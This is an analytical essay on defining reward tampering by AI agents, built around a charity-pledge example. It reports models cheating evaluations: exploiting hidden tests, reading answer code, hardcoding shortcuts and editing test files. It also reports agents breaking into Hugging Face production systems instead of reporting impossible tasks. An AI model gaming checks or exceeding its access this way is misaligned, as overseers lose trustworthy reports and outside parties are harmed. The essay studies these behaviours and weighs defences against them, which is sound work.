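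### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators can't leave such questions open, because they have to record a score. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

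METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its results by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
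|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if they had not happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest figure is the one to use for judging how much work the model can do by permitted means. It counts those attempts as failures, though, and a failure doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, since it may have found an easier way first. Leaving the attempts out avoids that assumption, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. The highest figure counts every answer the grader accepted. It would be the right one if METR had asked the model to get past the grader, which it had not.

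METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. If so, an evaluator who forgot to mention a restriction could raise or lower a model's measured time horizon, depending on the scoring rule.

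The choice of rule mattered much less in *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task. Fourteen models attempted every task eight times, for 2,912 trials in total. The researchers counted a trial as an exploit attempt if the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering work. They found 38 such trials, or 1.3%. Thirty had already scored zero, and the researchers set the other eight to zero.

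This lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and did not change the ranking. The grader ran separately from the agent's workspace and used its own clean copy of the checking code, so attempts to alter it did not raise any scores. METR had few long tasks, so a handful of exploits among them could determine the result.

Before the benchmark opened, Cole and colleagues also ran red-team trials in which they told agents to maximize their scores without completing the engineering work, and sometimes gave them the grader's source code. When an agent succeeded, the researchers could repair the task. The agent had done what it was told, although the same commands would have earned a zero in one of the 2,912 later trials.

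The definition of an exploit attempt refers to "intended" work, so borderline attempts need judgement. In a task to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python programming language, Google's Gemini 4 Argon added special shortcuts for the functions it could see, which Cole and colleagues discuss as an exploit. In their analysis of failed work, they describe how OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them, which they treat as a failure to think beyond the examples. The two behaviours are similar, since an engineer who tunes too narrowly may write nearly the same code as an agent that games the examples. Cole and colleagues scored the final work on cases the agents had never seen, where Argon's shortcuts failed, so for many borderline attempts they didn't need to know what the agent was trying to do.

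## What a definition of tampering must say about the task

Benchmark designers can often tell good work from tampering by scoring agents on hidden cases, without asking what an agent was trying to do. Most task-givers have no hidden cases, so they need another way to tell the two apart.

Suppose a charity uses an AI assistant to write to possible donors. Its job is to raise new money by making true statements, and its score is the total of the pledges recorded on the charity's web form. The table compares four strategies, with invented figures. The last column shows what donors outside the charity had paid six months later.

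| What the assistant does | Pledges recorded | New money collected |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an accurate appeal | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Sends the appeal with a false claim that a sponsor will match every gift | $18,000 | $16,000 |
| Sends the accurate appeal and collects $20,000 in pledges that nobody means to honour | $30,000 | $9,000 |
| Sends the accurate appeal and puts $30,000 of the charity's own money through the form | $40,000 | $9,000 |

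The blanket definition counts all four strategies as tampering, because the assistant always acts to raise the total. The gap definition does better, since only the last two strategies show a clear gap between signal and target once the charity allows for some donors forgetting or changing their minds. But the gap definition doesn't distinguish the false claim from the honest appeal, and it works only because someone has already decided which money to count. If the charity had compared the pledges with all the money that came through the form, the last strategy would have looked the most reliable, since $39,000 of the $40,000 arrived.

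Under a *task-relative definition*, whether an action counts as tampering depends on the stated task. The examples of the thermostat, the game, the search for approval and the persuasion job each illustrate something the task statement must include.

### The terms of a task

In the thermostat example, three people wanted the same reading but each needed the agent to use a different tool, so the statement must name the target. The charity's target is new money from outside.

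The statement must also describe the measurement channel and how far it may vary. The charity's channel is the promises people enter on the form, which are informative because people who make a promise usually mean to keep it. The charity could therefore require that at least 95% of the recorded dollars come from outsiders who mean to pay. This condition restricts how the entries come about, not how much money arrives. In a recession, many sincere donors might be unable to pay, and the charity would collect far less than it had recorded even though nobody had interfered with the form.

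Such ranges cause a problem in the thermostat example, because an agent that is allowed an error of one degree can keep the tenant one degree too cold all winter. A limit on the average error would prevent this without anyone having to determine the agent's motives. Draughts and sunshine push the reading in both directions, so their effects largely cancel out over a month, but a raised offset always pushes it the same way.

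Checking the channel can be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm, earns reward for net profit, and subtly changes the function that computes the profit. The firm could expose these changes by regularly selling everything it owns, but this would cost too much, so it loses a lot of value before it realizes what has happened. A stated range is still useful here, because a cooperative agent can use it to know what to leave alone even when nobody is checking.

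For games, a definition of tampering must list the permitted means, because a program that rewrites the chessboard can reach the same final position as one that wins legally. Such a list can also excuse actions that disturb the measurement channel. Drilling pupils for an exam may raise their marks more than their knowledge, but in *Defining AI wireheading* Armstrong doesn't count this as wireheading, except in extreme cases, because teachers would do this kind of thing anyway. Schools permit drilling, and people who read the marks know that it happens, but no school permits a teacher to hand out the exam paper the night before.

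When the task is to win approval, a definition of tampering must state the conditions under which approval counts. A charity that only wants money can accept a pledge from anyone who means to pay, but one that uses pledges to judge what the public thinks of its work needs them to come from donors who know the facts.

When the task is persuasion, a definition of tampering also needs a baseline, because people change without the agent's help. Carroll and colleagues compare the agent with one that does nothing, but sometimes the harm comes from doing nothing. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that avoids the user prevents a correction, but so would an agent that stood still. By that standard, avoiding the user makes no difference.

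Everitt and colleagues use a different baseline in one of their remedies. Their agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy, which in the grid is to go to the user and stay there. Avoiding the user leaves the reward parameters wrong when the safe policy would have left them right. The charity should choose its baseline the same way. If donors email the assistant to cancel their pledges and it does nothing, the total stays too high, so the right comparison is with an assistant that passes cancellations on.

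Finally, the statement must specify who may change the terms and when. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't clear whether the assistant should obey. But suppose the assistant has been soothing her worries about her health because this makes her easier to satisfy. Her new request is then partly a result of the assistant's influence, so it is weak evidence that the task has changed. One possible rule lets Alice change her instructions at any time unless the assistant has been working to make her want the change.

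A definition of tampering must also say which changes to a measurement are part of the task. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that manages an economy and earns reward for good economic indicators. It finds ways to influence survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment doesn't. Statistical offices also revise their survey methods, and sometimes the reported figure falls as a result. We don't call this tampering, because deciding how to measure unemployment is their job.

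### The definition

We can write a task as

T = (G, R, M, C, π₀, A)

where G is the target, R is the range within which the signal's dependence on the target may vary, M is the list of permitted means, C is the evaluator's reference conditions, π₀ is the baseline policy, and A is the rule about who may change the terms and when. For any policy π, let F(π) be the set of conditions on this list that fail when the agent follows π:

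- the way the signal depends on G stays within R
- the evaluator's state satisfies C
- the terms of T change only as A allows

Then π tampers relative to T if and only if F(π) contains a failure that is not in F(π₀) and that M does not permit.

An agent tampers if it disturbs the evaluator's condition, the terms of the task, or the link between the signal and the target, in a way that the task doesn't allow and that would not have happened under the baseline.

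The definition leaves out motive, so a robot that accidentally knocks over its sensor counts as tampering if the baseline robot would have avoided doing so. Ordinary accidents don't count if the baseline is an equally clumsy robot with no reason to tamper, like the baseline agent of Kumar and colleagues.

Gaming also falls outside the definition. Suppose the form immediately records a promise of $10 a month as $120, and the assistant steers everyone towards monthly giving, which many donors later stop. The pledges are sincere and the form works as the charity built it, so none of the conditions fails. The charity has chosen a poor score. Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle prohibit every form of tampering if the state of the world recorded its effects. If the charity could have penalized false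 entries but didn't, one might say that an assistant making them is only exploiting a badly written rule.

### Applying the definition to the pledges

The definition gives the following verdicts on the charity's assistant.

| What the assistant does | Recorded dollars from outsiders who mean to pay | Only true statements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate appeal | 100% | Yes | Success |
| False claim of matching gifts | 100% | No | Breach of permitted means |
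| Pledges nobody means to honour | 33% | Yes | Tampering |
| The charity's own money | 25% | Yes | Tampering |

The assistant can collect empty pledges without lying, by truthfully explaining that a pledge costs nothing and that nobody will enforce it. It can also move the charity's own money without telling donors anything. A rule against false statements would therefore miss both cases. They are tampering because the form receives false information about who has promised to give, just as the camera in the grid received false information when the agent covered its lens with fake diamonds.

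The false claim about matching gifts breaks the rule against false statements, but it isn't tampering. The charity wanted new money, and the donors who believed the claim meant to pay. The charity collected 89% of the recorded total, almost the same share as after the honest appeal, so the total is about as reliable as before.

Many people would still think the lie worse, because it deceives the donors, whereas the false entries mainly mislead the charity. The classification matters because the charity would need different checks for each. It could find the false entries by comparing the pledges with payments from outsiders, but someone would have to read the letters to find the lie.

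The lie would become tampering if the charity published its total as a measure of public support. Each donor would then also be an evaluator of the charity's work, and the reference conditions would require that donors know what they are supporting. Someone who gave only because the letter falsely said a sponsor had promised to double the gift would not meet those conditions.

### What other definitions leave to the word "intended"

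The table shows how much of a task's terms five earlier definitions supply.

| Term | Everitt and colleagues | *Defining AI wireheading* | Skalse and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The "intended" reward function | An "implicit goal" | The true reward function | The true reward function | Open, since a person may have several reward functions |
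| Channel and its range | Yes, with an "intended" range | A narrow channel "intended" to measure the goal | No | Value stored compared with value read, without a range | No |
| Permitted means | Partly, as conditions the user assumes | No | Only by leaving policies out of the comparison | No | No |
| Reference conditions | Partly, through the same conditions | No | No | Preferences before "any manipulation" | Open, since every state the person could reach may count |
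| Baseline | Only in a remedy | No | No | A baseline agent | Doing nothing |
| Who may change the terms | The user, by updating the reward function | No | No | No | No |

Everitt and colleagues supply the most of what a definition needs, but they use the single word "intended" for the target, the range and the conditions on the reward function. They also restrict their analysis to one fixed task, so they don't have to deal with Alice changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues give the clearest baseline but don't specify a channel, because they assume everyone knows how a person would rate each event. These limits aren't faults, since each paper addresses a narrower question.

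The charity's figures show what can go wrong when a term is missing. Suppose we apply Skalse and colleagues' test for hackable measures to an assistant that can choose only among the accurate appeal, the empty pledges and the charity's own money. All three collect $9,000, so no switch that raises the recorded total lowers the money collected, and the pair of measures is unhackable. Adding the false claim makes the pair hackable, because the false claim records less than the empty pledges but collects more. The result therefore depends on whether the assistant can make the false claim, which has nothing to do with whether the form contains false entries. The test checks whether pursuing the proxy could leave the charity with less money, but in this example the false entries only make the total useless for planning.

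Adding a baseline doesn't solve this by itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a 2024 definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that uses a reference policy. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under this policy is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the accurate appeal is the reference, the policy that records the most pledges uses the charity's own money. It collects exactly as much as the accurate appeal, so the definition doesn't count it as hacking. It would if the assistant had neglected its letters while moving the money around and collected only $8,000.

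### Does the definition excuse whatever the task-giver wants?

Suppose the charity's director tells the assistant that she doesn't care about donations and only wants the form to show $40,000 before the trustees meet. Putting the charity's own money through the form would then meet her goal. It seems that anyone can make tampering count as good work just by wanting it.

But the trustees have also set a task. They use the form to find out how much the public has promised, so the same action is tampering relative to their task. Similarly, the AI in Armstrong's story served its builders but corrupted the inspection the government relied on. The two verdicts are compatible because the first is about what the director wanted to bring about, while the second is about what the trustees wanted to know.

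Deciding which task the assistant should follow requires an order of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one for the company's own models, a "chain of command" that determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In the charity, the trustees have authority over the director, so she can't decide on her own that the total no longer means what they think it means. She could change its meaning with their agreement, for example to test the form.

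A ranking of authority can put the wrong person at the top. If a government orders an AI to frighten people out of voting, and nobody ranks above the government, the AI may carry out the order without tampering with anything. This is uncomfortable, but we can still condemn the order for what it does to the voters, as we can condemn the delivery robot's route through the playground. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong holds that every case of wireheading is a failure of value alignment, but not every such failure is wireheading.

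A task-giver also can't excuse an action by approving of it afterwards. The director might ask for new donations in the ordinary way, then see $40,000 on the form and decide that a high total was what she had always wanted. Carroll and colleagues call judging an AI by the person's final view "carte blanche for influence incentives". The action should therefore be judged by the terms in force when the assistant acted, and A governs any later change to them.

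### How much of the task does someone have to state?

A critic could accept all this and reply that the definition only moves the problem to listing the permitted means. *AI Finds A Way* points out that the reward and the constraints specify a task together. A full list of permitted means might therefore amount to a full description of the job, and anyone who could write that list could put it into the reward function and would hardly need a definition of tampering.

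Armstrong came to think that such problems require some specification of what people value, but only a partial one. A variant of Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example illustrates how partial it can be. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, but the proxy gives one point for any clean room. This does no harm, because any two clean rooms are worth more to the owner than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the proxy leads the robot to clean the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, instead of the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a specification can omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any detail it includes. By this standard, the charity needn't mention the length of the letters, but it has to mention whose money counts.

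Most of the terms also concern the measurement rather than the work. The charity can state which entries count without knowing how to write a good appeal. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used a short definition of this kind for programming agents. A run counts as reward hacking if the agent supplies a canned answer instead of computing one, or if it edits the test files. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing how to solve the problem. But because it is so simple, it counts an agent that corrects a faulty test and then solves the problem properly as a hacker, and it misses an agent that finds some other way to fool the tests.

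The critic could still suspect that the terms presuppose the verdict they are used to reach. That is true if the charity permits "all proper means", because someone still has to decide which means are proper. But we could apply "outsiders who mean to pay" by finding out who the donors are and whether they mean to pay, without having any opinion about the assistant.

### When the instructions leave something out

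Most people state few of these terms. The charity may write only "Get as many pledges on the form as you can", and the assistant has to assume the rest.

A definition of tampering could permit anything that nobody has forbidden. The task-giver would then have to foresee every trick, and hardly anyone would think to forbid a charity's assistant from donating the charity's own money. Gomez recounts a much more serious case from 2026, in which agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI were given tasks that were impossible as configured. Instead of reporting the faults, they looked for ways around them and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes.

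The opposite default is to do only what the instructions expressly allow. The assistant would then send no appeal, because the charity didn't mention letters. A thermostat agent with this default would also refuse to correct a sensor on a cold wall. Carroll and colleagues' proposed test of unanimous approval can be just as restrictive.

A third default is to presume that the signal is evidence of something the task-giver cares about, and that the ordinary rules of the activity apply. The assistant would then appeal for real gifts and tell the truth, and a program told to win at chess would make legal moves. This presumption is sometimes wrong. An engineer who only wanted to test whether the form can handle large totals would get letters to strangers instead of test entries, but she would quickly notice and could explain what she wanted. If the assistant wrongly presumed that only the total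 mattered, the charity would see an excellent result and might plan its budget around $40,000. The third default is therefore safer, even if it is wrong fairly often, because people notice its mistakes.

The assistant could also ask. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". When a model works on its own, OpenAI also expects it to fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

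One way to make "as appropriate" more precise is to compare costs. Let p be the probability that the task-giver would object, L the loss if the assistant goes ahead anyway, and c the cost of asking. The assistant should ask if

p × L > c

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the charity would object to the assistant putting its own money through the form, and that in that case the false total would lead the charity to overspend by $30,000. The expected loss is $1,500, so it is well worth emailing the charity to ask. If the assistant is choosing between two email subject lines, and has the same 5% chance of picking one that loses $10, the expected loss is 50 cents, and it should choose without asking.

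The weak point is p, because the agent has to estimate it. An agent trained to raise the total may learn to judge consent likely whenever consent would raise the total. A safer rule is to ask before any action on the measurement channel, however likely consent seems, and to use the estimate for everything else. The thermostat agent would then have to ask before it corrected the sensor on the cold wall. Asking takes a little time, but the tenant has to answer only once.

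### Does asking first work?

Gomez tested a written policy and a reporting tool, separately and together. The policy prohibited editing the test files and hardcoding answers. The tool let the model send its concern about the tests to an independent authority instead of carrying on. Eight language models from five developers attempted nine programming problems whose test programs were faulty, for example because they rejected valid solutions. Under each condition, each model tried each problem five times, for a total of 360 runs.

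| What Gomez added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against reward hacking | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

Stating the permitted means helped more than offering a way to report faults, and doing both worked best. Of the runs in which a model filed a report, 98.7% involved no hacking. Models solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, a difference that could easily be chance. Gomez checked solutions independently of the faulty tests, so models that reported a fault got credit for correct work.

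The results are less conclusive about models in general. Gomez left out six other models because they rarely hacked the tests even without the policy or the tool, so an average across all the models would be lower than 23.6%. There were only nine problems, and their initial hacking rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. With both measures in place, all 19 remaining hacks came from two of Google's Gemini models, and 15 of those hacks involved editing the test files, which the policy expressly prohibited. One of the two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with only the policy or only the tool than with neither.

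An agent also has to notice that it has something to ask about. Gomez cites a study in which Luo and colleagues gave 13 models tasks that nobody could complete. Most of the models stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that has its own reason to ask the user for corrections, because it treats them as evidence about the reward function it should pursue. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, this agent visits the user as soon as possible. But the same reason could lead it to interrogate the user by force. It would also ignore a correction it judged uninformative, and it could judge wrongly if its designer gave it a wrong model of how people give corrections.

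The answer also depends on who gives it and what they know. OpenAI warns that an assistant may follow malicious instructions hidden in a website, and an assistant that accepts permission from anyone may get it from the wrong person. Even the right person may misunderstand the question. If the charity's assistant asks the director whether it may "include all available funds in the campaign total", she may agree without realizing that this includes the charity's own savings. Her permission should count only if she understands what she is permitting, so the task needs reference conditions for the task-giver as well as the evaluator.
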